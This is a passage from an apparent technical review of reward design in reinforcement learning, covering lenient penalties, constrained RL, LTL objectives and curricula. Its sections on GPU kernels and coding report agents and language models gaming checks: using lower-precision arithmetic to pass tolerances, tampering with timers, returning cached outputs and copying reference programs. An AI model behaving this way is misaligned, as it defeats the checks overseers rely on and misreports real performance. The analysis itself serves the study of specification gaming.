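This does not show that the trained cars learned to crash. Arriving safely earned more than crashing under all nine rewards, so a skilled driver with a clear road had no reason to crash. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the publications they reviewed. They suggest that the researchers, who mostly designed their rewards by trial and error, would have noticed such behaviour and changed the reward. The one learned loophole they mention, the racing car staying in the middle of the track, came from a shaping reward, not a low penalty.

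A low collision penalty matters more when the reward also penalizes safe behavior. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle. If the car receives a small penalty for every moment it waits, the total can exceed the penalty for a collision, so the car might drive into the obstacle. The roundabout reward subtracted 1 point for each second the car stood still, so a car facing an obstacle that would not move would lose fewer points by hitting it whenever more than ten seconds of the attempt remained.

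Even on an open road, a low penalty for crashing makes it worthwhile to hurry. Suppose a driver earns 1 point for arriving and loses 0.001 points per second of travel. A careful driver takes 600 seconds and crashes once in 1,000 trips, while a hurried one takes 500 seconds and crashes once in 100. For simplicity, assume that trips with a crash take just as long.

| Penalty for a crash | Average return, careful driver | Average return, hurried driver |
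|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.480 |
| 200 | 0.199 | −1.510 |

With the lower penalty, an agent that has mastered both styles will choose the one that crashes ten times as often. Observers might attribute these crashes to imperfect learning, although the agent is maximising its reward correctly.

More recent driving rewards can be lenient too. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision, but the attempt continues after a crash. A car that has one collision and still arrives earns 0.25, more than it would get by standing still. But reaching the goal without a collision earns 1, so the agent still has a good incentive to learn to avoid them.

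### Raising the penalty as the agent improves

Knox and colleagues argue that the reward for a driving task should not be lenient just because a severe penalty can stall learning. They accept that an algorithm might learn, correctly, that its current policy is too dangerous to drive, and then get stuck not moving. But how large a penalty an agent can tolerate depends on its current skill, and the definition of good driving should not depend on that. They suggest starting with a better policy or treating the leniency as temporary shaping, where the designer first fixes the true penalty, then begins training with a smaller one and gradually raises it to the true value.

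The formula for the indifference point shows roughly how fast the designer can raise the penalty. If success earns 1 and parking earns 0, driving is worthwhile when the penalty is below p/(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. That limit is 1 for an agent that succeeds half the time, 9 at a success rate of 90%, and 99 at 99%. If the designer raises the penalty faster than the limit rises, the agent may stop driving. If the true penalty is 200 and the agent never gets beyond 99%, it should end up parked, because it is not safe enough to drive.

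Several recent systems use schedules of this kind:

- *CORAL* (2026) trains a simulated car in stages. The penalty for running a red light is absent from the first stage and phases in from the second.
- *SEA-Nav* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to cross cluttered spaces. Early on, a collision seldom ends an attempt, so the robot can keep exploring. A counter goes up when the robot finishes near its goal and down when it finishes far away, and a higher count makes it more likely that a collision ends the attempt. Each attempt that ends this way also incurs a penalty, to keep the robot from exploiting repeated collisions.
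- *VLA-Stem* (2026) first trains a robot controller without any obstacles and then adds them, and it also changes the reward weights between stages.

SEA-Nav is the closest to what Knox and colleagues had in mind, because its strictness depends on the robot's measured success. CORAL shows how a schedule could defeat its own purpose, because its bonus for arriving also grows, by 40% of the base amount per stage. The indifference point depends on the ratio between penalty and reward, so any penalty that grew more slowly than the bonus would become more lenient in effect.

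Knox and colleagues proposed the schedule without testing it. Engineers use the idea in the newer systems, but they combine it with many other techniques in each one, so good performance would not show how much the schedule contributed. A schedule also restores the intended objective only if training continues after the penalty reaches its full value. If a team stops earlier because the agent looks competent, the agent will have been trained only on a more lenient reward than the team intended.

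### Limiting harm instead of pricing it

Constrained reinforcement learning spares the designer from choosing a penalty by hand. The designer instead sets a limit on some cost, such as the number of collisions per 1,000 km, and trains the agent to earn the highest reward within that limit. A common algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is well within it. However, an unskilled agent exceeds the limit from the start, so λ may climb until the agent stops moving.

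*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested a simpler version with a fixed λ, which is an ordinary penalty. A cleaning robot moves around a grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It earns reward for every square that doesn't look dirty to a sensor, so it can either carry the dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. When trained on this reward, the robot covered two pieces and put none in the bin.

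Osei then charged the robot 2 points for each piece it covered, and the same amount if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The new robot covered nothing and put two of the four pieces in the bin. The charge targets the gap between the sensor's reward and real cleaning exactly, because each piece that the robot removes from the sensor's view ends up in one of three ways:

| What happens to a piece of dirt | Sensor reward | Truly cleaned | Cost |
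|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot puts it in the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the sensor reward equals true cleaning (the number of pieces in the bin) plus cost. If a designer could cap the cost at K, true cleaning would be at least the sensor reward minus K. The new robot covered nothing but had a total cost of 1, so it must have ended the attempt holding a piece of dirt.

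The stricter reward made the task hard to learn again, because covering dirt takes one action, while disposing of it takes a long sequence that the robot was unlikely to find by chance. Osei therefore filled half of each training batch with demonstrations of proper cleaning, and trained the second robot for 800 episodes instead of 500. Because of these changes, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty alone. It also used only one layout. Osei built the flaw in deliberately, so the experiment is not an example of a developer relaxing a task to make it learnable.

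### A grader that overlooked invalid commands

The other way to relax a task is to make its check more lenient. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how lenient grading damaged the training of a 27-billion-parameter language model. In part of the training, the model handled office tasks by issuing commands to tools such as email and calendars. Part of the reward came from a second language model's judgement of this work, and this grading did not sufficiently penalise commands with invalid syntax.

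At training step 93, one attempt earned the full reward of 1.0 even though the system had rejected 90 of the model's commands in 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 attempts used for training on these tasks contained rejected commands, which affected 94.3% of the turns. The reward then collapsed. The researchers tightened the grading to give credit only for commands that had succeeded, and made three further repairs, each time restarting from an earlier point:

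1. They returned to step 70 and deducted 0.1 for each malformed command, down to a minimum reward of zero. Performance deteriorated again at step 146.
2. They returned to step 130, cut the maximum length of an attempt from 150 turns to 50 and halved the amount of text the model could produce. The reward collapsed again at step 187.
3. They returned to step 170, and now ended an attempt with zero reward at the first malformed command. Training stayed stable until step 270.

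One weakness of the first repair is that ten malformed commands cancel even a full reward, so the next eighty add no further penalty. The last repair was much stricter, and the model may have been able to learn under it because most of its commands were already valid when it started. Since each repair kept the earlier ones in place, the runs do not show whether the last would have worked alone. In the next stage of training, the researchers went back to deducting 0.1, but still ended the attempt when the model issued a malformed command.

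Zhang and colleagues treat the lenient grading as a weakness they discovered, not a choice they made to help the model learn. They did deliberately give partial credit to unsuccessful attempts on these tasks, but that is a separate part of the reward. The model was probably not gaming the grader either, since a malformed command gains nothing. The grading failed to discourage this bad habit, which then spread until the model could no longer do its tasks.

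### Numerical tolerances in GPU programs

Exploitation is easier to see in tasks that involve writing GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The goal is usually to make a kernel faster without changing its results. But computers round numbers, so a faster kernel that adds them in a different order may get a slightly different answer. A check that required identical output would reject good kernels, so checking programs accept any result within a set tolerance.

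In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, the most common exploit took advantage of this allowance. Agents computed with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which is faster but less precise, then converted the results back so that they passed the check. They did this in 259 kernels, or 6.4% of all submissions. Exploits of all kinds, including tampering with the timer, made up 14.5%. The agents were solving benchmark problems and were not learning from the score.

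*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports a similar exploit during reinforcement learning. Some kernels stored an earlier output and returned it for new inputs, and the old answer was occasionally close enough to pass. For example, the average of a million random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 will usually be within about 0.002 of zero. With a tolerance of 0.01, a kernel could keep returning an earlier average and pass without calculating a new one.

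These tolerances are needed to accept legitimate solutions, so they are not evidence that anyone relaxed a check to help a model learn. Tightening them would catch some exploits but also reject some correct kernels. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids this trade-off by running each kernel inside a complete AI model and measuring the model's accuracy. Harmless rounding differences have little effect on that accuracy, while larger errors build up as they pass through the model.

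Stricter checks do little good if the learner can't pass them honestly. *Kevin* (2025), which trained language models to write kernels, found that a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. When a model can't write a correct kernel, copies are likely to be the only attempts that earn a reward, so training strongly reinforces copying. Shortcuts were also overrepresented among rewarded attempts in an early run on Zhang and colleagues' software tasks, where the model recovered existing solutions left in its environment in 12% of all attempts but in 43% of those that earned a reward.

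Kevin switched to a more capable model with 32 billion parameters. The new model still took shortcuts, rewriting the easy operations and leaving the important ones to the existing library. Kevin then gave zero reward to any answer that called the library's functions, a rule that would have left the smaller model with almost nothing to learn from.

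## Logical requirements that cannot be learned, and their weaker substitutes

Some requirements have no time limit. For example, a robot should never hit a person, and it should keep returning to its charger for as long as it is switched on. Such requirements are hard to express as a reward for each step, so researchers have tried to train agents directly on the requirements, written in logic. But for most of these requirements, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a fixed amount of experience. Researchers therefore use weaker substitutes, and the best policy for a substitute can be a poor one for the original.

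### Requirements written in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Engineers first used it to verify that systems behave correctly. Its formulas combine simple facts about the current state, such as "the robot is at the charger", with operators such as ¬ ("not"), G ("always") and F ("eventually").

| Requirement | Formula | What a finite stretch of behaviour can settle |
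|---|---|---|
| Always avoid X | G ¬X | Failure, but never success |
| Eventually reach Y | F Y | Success, but never failure |
| Visit Z again and again | G F Z | Neither |

An infinite run either satisfies the formula or violates it, and the agent's objective is to maximise the probability of satisfying it. The designer doesn't have to choose any weights, and can check the trained policy against the same formula.

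Other requirements have a deadline, such as "stay safe for the next 100 steps". A requirement is finitary if there is some number H such that the first H steps always determine whether an attempt satisfies it. None of the three requirements in the table is finitary.

### Why no algorithm can offer a guarantee

The usual standard for a learning guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a risk δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the algorithm must have at least a 90% chance of finding a policy whose probability of success is within 5 percentage points of the best possible. It must do this in every environment, after an amount of experience that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. The amount can't depend on how likely each action is to lead to each state, because the agent doesn't know these probabilities. Algorithms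 with PAC guarantees exist for discounted rewards.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL requirement has such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary. Their proof uses two environments that look identical until something rare happens. In both, the agent starts in a room with two buttons and has to reach an exit eventually. Each press of one button opens the exit with probability p, each press of the other drops the agent into a pit with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The two environments differ only in which button does which.

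1. An agent that always presses the correct button is certain to get out, however small p is, because it has unlimited time.
2. A press that helps in one environment does harm in the other, so any policy's chances of success in the two environments add up to 1. No policy can be close to perfect in both.
3. The chance that nothing happens in N presses is at least (1 − p)^N. The agent then has no evidence about which environment it is in, so in at least one of them its choice is wrong half the time or more.
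4. The risk of a bad policy in that environment is therefore at least ½(1 − p)^N. For this to be no more than δ, N must be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, this means at least 16 presses if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, which could be smaller still, so no number of presses fixed in advance is enough.

The proof extends to every other LTL requirement that is not finitary. Each one has a pattern of behaviour that would satisfy or violate the requirement if it continued for ever, but that could be followed at any time by behaviour with the opposite result. For "always avoid X", the pattern is avoiding X. Yang, Littman and Carbin build this pattern into the room with the buttons.

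A deadline removes the difficulty. If the agent had to reach the exit within 1,000 steps and p were one in a million, even the correct button would work less than 0.1% of the time, so a wrong guess would lower the chance of success by less than 0.1 percentage points. Without a deadline, the guess determines whether the agent is certain to succeed or certain to fail.

Better exploration would not help either, though it would in the combination lock, because the theorem also covers learners that can try any action in any state. Yang, Littman and Carbin tested several existing algorithms with values of p from 0.1 to 0.001. The experience needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

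### An example in which the substitute reverses the choice

Suppose an agent must choose once between two ways of operating. Under A, it fails with probability 0.0001 at each step. Under B, it fails immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise never fails. If the requirement is that the agent always stays safe, A meets it with probability 0, because a small risk repeated at every step eventually produces a failure. B meets it with probability 0.5, so B is the better choice.

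If the designer asks only for 1,000 safe steps, A succeeds with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.905, while B still scores 0.5. The learnable requirement therefore selects the policy that is certain to violate the original one. Other substitutes can have the same effect:

| Objective | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safe for 1,000 steps | 0.905 | 0.5 |
| Safe for 10,000 steps | 0.368 | 0.5 |
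| Discounted safe steps, γ = 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.5 |
| Discounted safe steps, γ = 0.99999 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| Safe until a random deadline, 1,000 steps away on average | 0.909 | 0.5 |

Each discounted score is a fraction of what an agent that never failed would earn. The random deadline comes from geometric LTL, a variant of LTL in which "always" and "eventually" expire with a set probability at each step.

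B becomes the better choice once the deadline exceeds 6,931 steps or γ exceeds about 0.9999. So a designer who knew A's failure rate could pick a substitute that gives the right answer. But if the rate were one in a million, γ would have to exceed about 0.999999, and a learner that has never seen A fail can't tell the two rates apart.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to show that safety requirements are not robust, meaning that a tiny error in modeling the environment can make the chosen policy worthless. A would score 1 if its failure rate were exactly zero, but it scores 0 at any higher rate. Discounted rewards are robust, because a small change in the probabilities changes the returns only slightly. This makes them easier to learn from but unable to reproduce the sudden drop from 1 to 0.

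### Keeping the requirement and weakening the guarantee

A designer can also keep the requirement unchanged and accept a weaker guarantee about learning. One approach is to assume something about the environment, such as a minimum probability for any event that can happen. Suppose the designer knows that A either never fails or fails at least once in 10,000 steps on average. If A could fail, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failure in 30,000 steps, so a record of that length without failures is good evidence that A is safe. This guarantee depends on the assumption being true. If A failed once in a billion steps, the record would probably still show no failures, and the designer would wrongly conclude that A is safe.

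Another approach is to have the algorithm estimate how good its policy is after a set amount of training. Yang, Littman and Carbin cite an algorithm that returns a policy along with an estimate of ε. This leaves the requirement unchanged, but the estimate can be as high as 1, which gives no information about the policy.

### Which translations preserve the best policy

Most learning algorithms need a reward, so researchers usually translate a logical requirement into one. Alur and colleagues ask when this is safe. They call a translation "optimality preserving" if every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the requirement, whatever the environment's probabilities are. The reward may come from a reward machine, which records relevant parts of the past and can use them to assign different rewards to the same action.

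No discounted reward passes this test for "eventually reach Y" or "always avoid X", even with memory. Suppose a short route reaches the goal in one step 90% of the time and otherwise never, while a long route always reaches it but takes 100 steps. The long route better satisfies "eventually reach the goal". But with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted from the start of the attempt, the short route is worth about 0.89 and the long one about 0.37. A high enough γ would fix this case, but for any γ below 1 there is an environment where the reliable route is so slow that it is worth less than the unreliable one.

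Average rewards do better because they can express these requirements exactly. For "eventually reach Y", a designer can give a reward of 0 at each step until the agent reaches Y and 1 at each step afterwards. Over an endless attempt, the average is 1 if the agent ever reaches Y and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of success. For "always avoid X", the reward is 1 per step until X happens and 0 from then on. Because these translations are exact, the original difficulty remains, and no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for average rewards in general.

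"Visit Z again and again" is harder to translate, because an average measures how often visits happen, while the requirement is only that they never stop. Suppose each visit earns a reward of 1. A policy that is certain to visit Z every ten steps always satisfies the requirement and has an average reward of 0.1. Another policy visits Z at every step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never visits it at all. Its average is 0.5, but it satisfies the requirement only half the time. Alur and colleagues proved that no single reward machine based on average rewards avoids this problem in every environment.

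They left open whether a machine tailored to the environment's states and actions, but not to its unknown probabilities, could do so. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proved that it can if the machine has a finite memory. Without memory, such a translation is impossible in general. The paper also gives an algorithm whose policies approach the best possible one as training continues without limit. This is consistent with the theorem of Yang, Littman and Carbin, because no one can know in advance how much training will be enough.

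### A translation that rewarded violations

In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed an early translation that turned out to be wrong. It converts an LTL formula into a Rabin automaton, a simple machine that follows the events of an attempt and records progress on the requirement. The automaton has one or more pairs of bad and good transitions. It accepts an attempt if, for at least one pair, the bad transitions eventually stop and the good ones continue for ever. The method picks one pair, rewards the agent for its good transitions and penalises it for the bad ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the requirement with certainty, then every reward-maximising policy does so too, given a suitable pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1.

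Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found two counterexamples. One is a two-by-two grid where the agent must eventually settle in one of two safe cells and never enter a forbidden one. It starts in the fourth cell, diagonally opposite the forbidden one. At each step, it can rest or move. A move takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p.

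The best plan is simple. One move always takes the agent to a safe cell, and it can then rest there for ever. But each of the automaton's pairs favours only one of the safe cells. An agent that lands in the other one does better under the reward by moving on, which takes it either back to the start or into the forbidden cell. With p = 0.5, let x be the chance of reaching the favoured cell from the start. The agent gets there directly half the time, and a quarter of the time it returns to the start after visiting the other safe cell, so

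x = 0.5 + 0.25x,

which gives x = 2/3. An agent that maximises this reward therefore enters the forbidden cell a third of the time, although it could have satisfied the requirement with certainty.

The other counterexample has only one pair and no penalties. The agent can choose an action that satisfies the requirement with certainty or a gamble that doesn't. When the gamble's odds are good enough, it earns a higher average reward, because the reward counts how often good transitions occur.

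These are mathematical counterexamples, not reports of agents that misbehaved in use, but they show that a perfect learner can maximise a reward while violating the requirement it was meant to express. Sadigh and colleagues did not knowingly relax the requirement. They needed a reward that standard algorithms could use, and they believed theirs was faithful to the original requirement.

### The repair and its hidden setting

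Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has only good transitions, called accepting transitions. An attempt satisfies the requirement if these continue for ever. The new automaton avoids the need to choose a pair in advance, and the reward works as follows:

1. Each time the agent makes an accepting transition, the attempt ends with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a setting slightly below 1.
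2. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the attempt ends in this way, and nothing otherwise.

If the accepting transitions never stop, the attempt is certain to end with a reward, whether they occur at every step or every ten steps. If they stop after k transitions, the chance of a reward is 1 − ζ^k. An agent that makes 40 accepting transitions and then gets stuck is rewarded 33% of the time with ζ = 0.99, but only 0.4% of the time with ζ = 0.9999.

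Hahn and colleagues proved that once ζ exceeds some threshold, every policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the requirement. If a policy can satisfy the requirement with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory. Otherwise, the threshold depends on the environment's unknown probabilities, so a designer can only choose a high ζ and hope it is high enough.

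A high ζ also makes the reward rarer. With ζ = 0.9999, the agent makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives a reward, and in an attempt of 80 steps its chance of receiving one is at most 0.8%. A low ζ can lead the learner to choose the wrong path, as Hahn and colleagues showed with a choice between two. One path had accepting transitions all along it but ended in a place without any. The other had none until the end, where they continued forever. With a low ζ, the learner rated the two paths as equally good and satisfied the requirement only half the time. With a high enough ζ, it reliably chose the correct path. In theory, any ζ would work in this example, but a learner working from estimates cannot detect a difference that is too small.

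### Why the substitutes are learnable

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, identify uniform continuity as a property that many learnable objectives share. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two attempts that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. What happens after step H can change the score by at most ε, so the algorithm can stop the attempt there and treat the task as one with a deadline.

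With discounted rewards, two attempts that are identical for long enough get nearly the same score. If every reward is between 0 and 1, everything after step H is worth at most γ^H/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is less than 0.01 after 917 steps. "Always avoid X" doesn't have this property. Two attempts can be identical for a million steps, but if X happens in only one of them at the next step, that one scores 0 and the other can still score 1.

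An objective is computable if a program can calculate its score to any desired precision from a finite part of the attempt. Every computable objective is uniformly continuous, and the program can also compute a suitable H. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that such objectives are PAC-learnable, even when the guarantee covers computing time as well as experience. An objective can also be PAC-learnable without being computable.

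They apply this result to discounted reward machines, geometric LTL and a 2020 relative of the Büchi method that uses two discount factors, and say that the same approach works for the rewards of Hahn and colleagues. Each is learnable once the designer fixes its settings. But the substitutes for LTL reproduce the original requirement only at settings that depend on unknown probabilities or exist only as a limit that no training run reaches. For this reason, Yang, Littman and Carbin describe Büchi-style rewards as proxies for the true objective.

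### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern guarantees that must hold even in the worst possible environment. They do not show that an agent will fail in a particular one, so a task without a guarantee may still be learnable in practice. Hahn and colleagues tested their method on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states. It found the highest possible probability of success in each, which they confirmed with a program that had full access to the model. Alur and colleagues note that similar algorithms have also worked in larger, continuous environments. They suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible but that the theory does not yet capture.

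Many practical tasks also have a deadline, and for these a finitary requirement matches the actual goal. For example, a robot that makes one decision per second and is inspected after an eight-hour shift only needs to be safe for 28,800 steps, and this requirement can be learned with a PAC guarantee.

Even with the guarantee, learning can take a lot of experience, because the amount required can grow with the deadline. A team with a limited budget might train for only 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of work. In the example above, the agent would then choose A, which gets through a full shift only about 6% of the time, while B does so half the time.

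## Making a task learnable without changing its goal

A developer can also keep the reward for success unchanged and change how the agent practices. The agent may start in easier places, work on easier problems or learn more from its failures, but it still gets full credit only for real success. If that isn't enough, the developer can add an easier reward for part of the training and then remove that reward. Most of these ideas come from robotics, and researchers have recently adapted several of them to language models.

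### Learning from failed attempts

Hindsight experience replay lets an agent learn from a failure by treating it as a success at something else. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. In their method, the policy receives the goal as an input, along with the state, and training works as follows:

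1. The agent attempts a goal and gets a reward of −1 at every step at which it has not reached it.
2. The algorithm stores the attempt as it happened.
3. It stores a second copy in which the goal is the state where the attempt ended, and recalculates the rewards for that goal.
4. The agent learns from both copies.

The second copy always contains a success, and the credit is accurate because the agent learns only that these actions lead to that state. A pass-rate reward, by contrast, counts a program that fails some tests as a partial success at the original task.

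Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on strings of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the goal is a randomly chosen string. At 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so random search will almost never find the right one. A standard algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with hindsight replay solved it for up to 50.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested its method on a simulated robot arm that had to push, slide and lift objects to target positions. The method worked better with sparse rewards than with the shaped rewards tested. The paper concluded that a shaped reward is often a compromise on the measure people care about. It also noted that the reward for Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking arm had five terms that needed careful weighting. The comparison doesn't rule out that a better shaped reward would have helped.

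The method needs a way to name, for any given state, a goal which that state satisfies, and an algorithm that can learn from attempts at other goals. It can fail if the agent never achieves anything resembling the real goal. At first, the researchers could not train the arm to lift a box to a target in the air, so they started half of the attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found that putting some of the targets on the table was enough. The method is hard to apply to language models because a wrong answer to one problem is seldom the right answer to another problem worth solving.

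### Separate policies for practice tasks

In *Learning by Playing* (2018), Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues describe a robot arm that practises simple skills on the way to a hard task. It gets auxiliary rewards for events such as touching something, moving an object or bringing two objects close together. Ordinary shaping would add these to the main reward, and a single policy would maximise the sum. Their method, SAC-X, keeps them apart:

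1. Each reward, including the main one, has its own policy.
2. A scheduler chooses which policy controls the arm for the next 150 steps.
3. Every policy learns from all of the arm's experience, but only its own reward counts towards its score.
4. The scheduler learns which sequences of policies earn the main reward.

Running one skill can make another easier to learn. A policy that moves objects leaves the arm next to an object, where the lifting policy can more easily find its reward.

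The separation would also remove the incentive that made Popov and colleagues' arm keep holding its brick. A stacking policy in SAC-X gets no reward for holding the brick, so trying to stack earns more on average than holding on, even if it seldom succeeds. Riedmiller and colleagues report that their arm learned to stack objects and tidy a table in simulation, and that the method could also learn from scratch on a real robot.

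SAC-X assumes that the designer can calculate every auxiliary reward and that the practice tasks lead towards the main task. If the practice tasks don't lead there, every sequence of policies earns zero reward on the main task, and the scheduler can't learn which sequence is better.

### Starting near the goal

Another old idea is to start training close to the goal. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes an early version, called learning from easy missions, which moved the starting point one step further from the goal in each new task. It estimated the distance from the goal's apparent size in a camera image.

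This would make the combination lock easy while still rewarding the agent only for opening it. Suppose the lock has 20 steps and the agent starts with 19 correct presses already made. Pressing at random then opens the lock half the time. Once the agent knows the last button, it starts with 18 presses made, so it again has only one button to discover. The first success takes two attempts on average at each of the 20 stages, or 40 in total, compared with about a million for an agent that always starts at the beginning.

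*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) automates the choice of starting points. The algorithm takes random actions from states near the goal to find new starting states, and favours those where the agent can make progress but does not succeed too easily. The developer must be able to place the agent in these states, which is much easier in a simulator than in a real kitchen. The random actions must also be able to lead back to the real starting point, which they cannot do if the task involves an irreversible step such as frying an egg.

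The selected starting points can also be unrepresentative. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) warn that the policy may then overfit to them, or that the starting points may move away from the goal too slowly. They trained several learners in parallel and periodically exchanged the networks that estimate returns, which improved performance and speed.

A language model can be given the first part of a known solution and trained to complete it, as in *Max Out GRPO Signal*. If training ends before the model has practised without these hints, it may have learned only to complete partial solutions.

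### Demonstrations

A developer can also show the agent examples of the task being done successfully. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the robot-arm tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues with an equally sparse reward, a penalty of 1 whenever the object was more than 5 centimetres from its target. The researchers did not let the arm start with the box in its gripper. Hindsight replay alone then failed every time on one of the three tasks, and the method with demonstrations did significantly better.

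Learning from demonstrations assumes that someone, or another program, can already do the task. Riedmiller and colleagues also warn that demonstrations can steer a policy towards a solution that isn't the best. An agent that learns only from the sparse reward may find a solution its designers had not thought of.

### Easier problems with the same checker

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. It solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. When a problem is too hard, the system generates many variants of it and trains on the proofs it finds until it can prove the original. The variants don't lower the standard, because a proof of a variant doesn't count as a proof of the original. However, people had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean, and if they had mistranslated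 one, the program would have rigorously checked a proof of the wrong statement.

The variants also have to teach something that carries over. Sun, Cao and colleagues studied this in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) using DELTA, a collection of programming problems generated from templates. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model writes its factory in a language the researchers invented for these problems, so it could not have seen solutions before. The target puzzles required a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each.

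The researchers trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families, which were about equally difficult:

- In one family, the factory had to recognise tapes that follow a repeating pattern. After this practice, the model learned to solve nearly all of the target puzzles.
- In the other, the factory had to read the colours as a binary number and accept it if it was large enough. After this practice, the model stayed at a low success rate on the target puzzles.

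Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the first family and the target both involving finding patterns. This is plausible, but comparing two families can't establish a rule for choosing others. Similarly, Prakash and Buvanesh found that habits learned on their smallest graphs did not carry over.

### Rewarding passed tests at first

Sun and colleagues also got the model to solve the target puzzles without any easier ones, by temporarily giving partial credit:

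| Training reward | Result on the target puzzles |
|---|---|
| 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early progress that levelled off after about 100 steps, with less than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Share of tests passed at first, then 1 only if all tests pass | About 450 steps with less than 1% fully correct, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The share of tests passed was a poor objective but useful early in training. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 programs. If one program in 10,000 is correct, a correct one appears about once every 13 steps. If one in 200 is correct, almost four appear per step. Partial credit was needed only until correct programs were frequent enough for the model to learn from the all-tests reward.

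Li and colleagues saw no lasting benefit from switching from one reward to the other, but their model could solve many of its problems without the switch. This suggests that switching is most useful when the model's success rate is close to zero, although Sun and colleagues also report faster and smoother learning when the model succeeds occasionally from the start.

Two methods made the sudden rise come earlier. The first stored correct programs and added up to three of them to the model's new attempts whenever the same puzzle came up again, but the model then improved more slowly. The second also showed the model which tests it had failed and let it continue its answer, but training became less stable, and the model often stuck to its incorrect program.

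Partial credit did not work for a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test. Switching to the all-tests reward at that point would not undo any bad behavior the model had learned, such as printing a fixed string, because the model cannot learn from that reward while every attempt fails.

Sometimes a developer only needs to train for longer. Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls, using the all-tests reward from the start because the model could already solve a few of the basic problems. Its success rate stayed near zero until around step 200, when it jumped to about 70%. A team that stopped the run at step 150 might have wrongly concluded that it had to change the reward.

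### Switching from distance to success

*AlphaCNOT* (Cossio, Lizzio Bosco and colleagues, 2026) used a temporary reward to train an agent to design quantum circuits with as few CNOT gates as possible. These gates act on two qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and are particularly prone to error. A circuit made of CNOT gates corresponds to a square table of zeros and ones, and each gate adds one row to another, with 1 + 1 = 0. The agent has to turn the table into the identity, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

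The plain reward is 1 for reaching the identity and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent almost never gets there, so the researchers first used a reward based on the number of entries that differ from the identity. They worried that this could teach the agent to be greedy, choosing only gates that immediately reduce that number. A greedy agent would get stuck on the four-qubit table with rows 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1011, which differs from the identity in five entries, because no single gate reduces the number of differences.

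They therefore trained one agent on the distance reward for the first half of training and the plain reward for the second half, and compared it with an agent trained on the distance reward throughout. The table shows the average number of gates on 100 random circuits, where lower is better.

| Qubits | Distance only, one attempt | Distance then plain, one attempt | Distance only, best of 100 | Distance then plain, best of 100 |
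|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.32 | 5.29 | 5.32 | 5.28 |
| 5 | 8.42 | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.06 |
| 6 | 12.07 | 11.50 | 11.38 | 10.97 |
| 7 | 16.79 | 16.15 | 15.49 | 14.99 |
| 8 | 23.28 | 23.05 | 20.11 | 20.62 |

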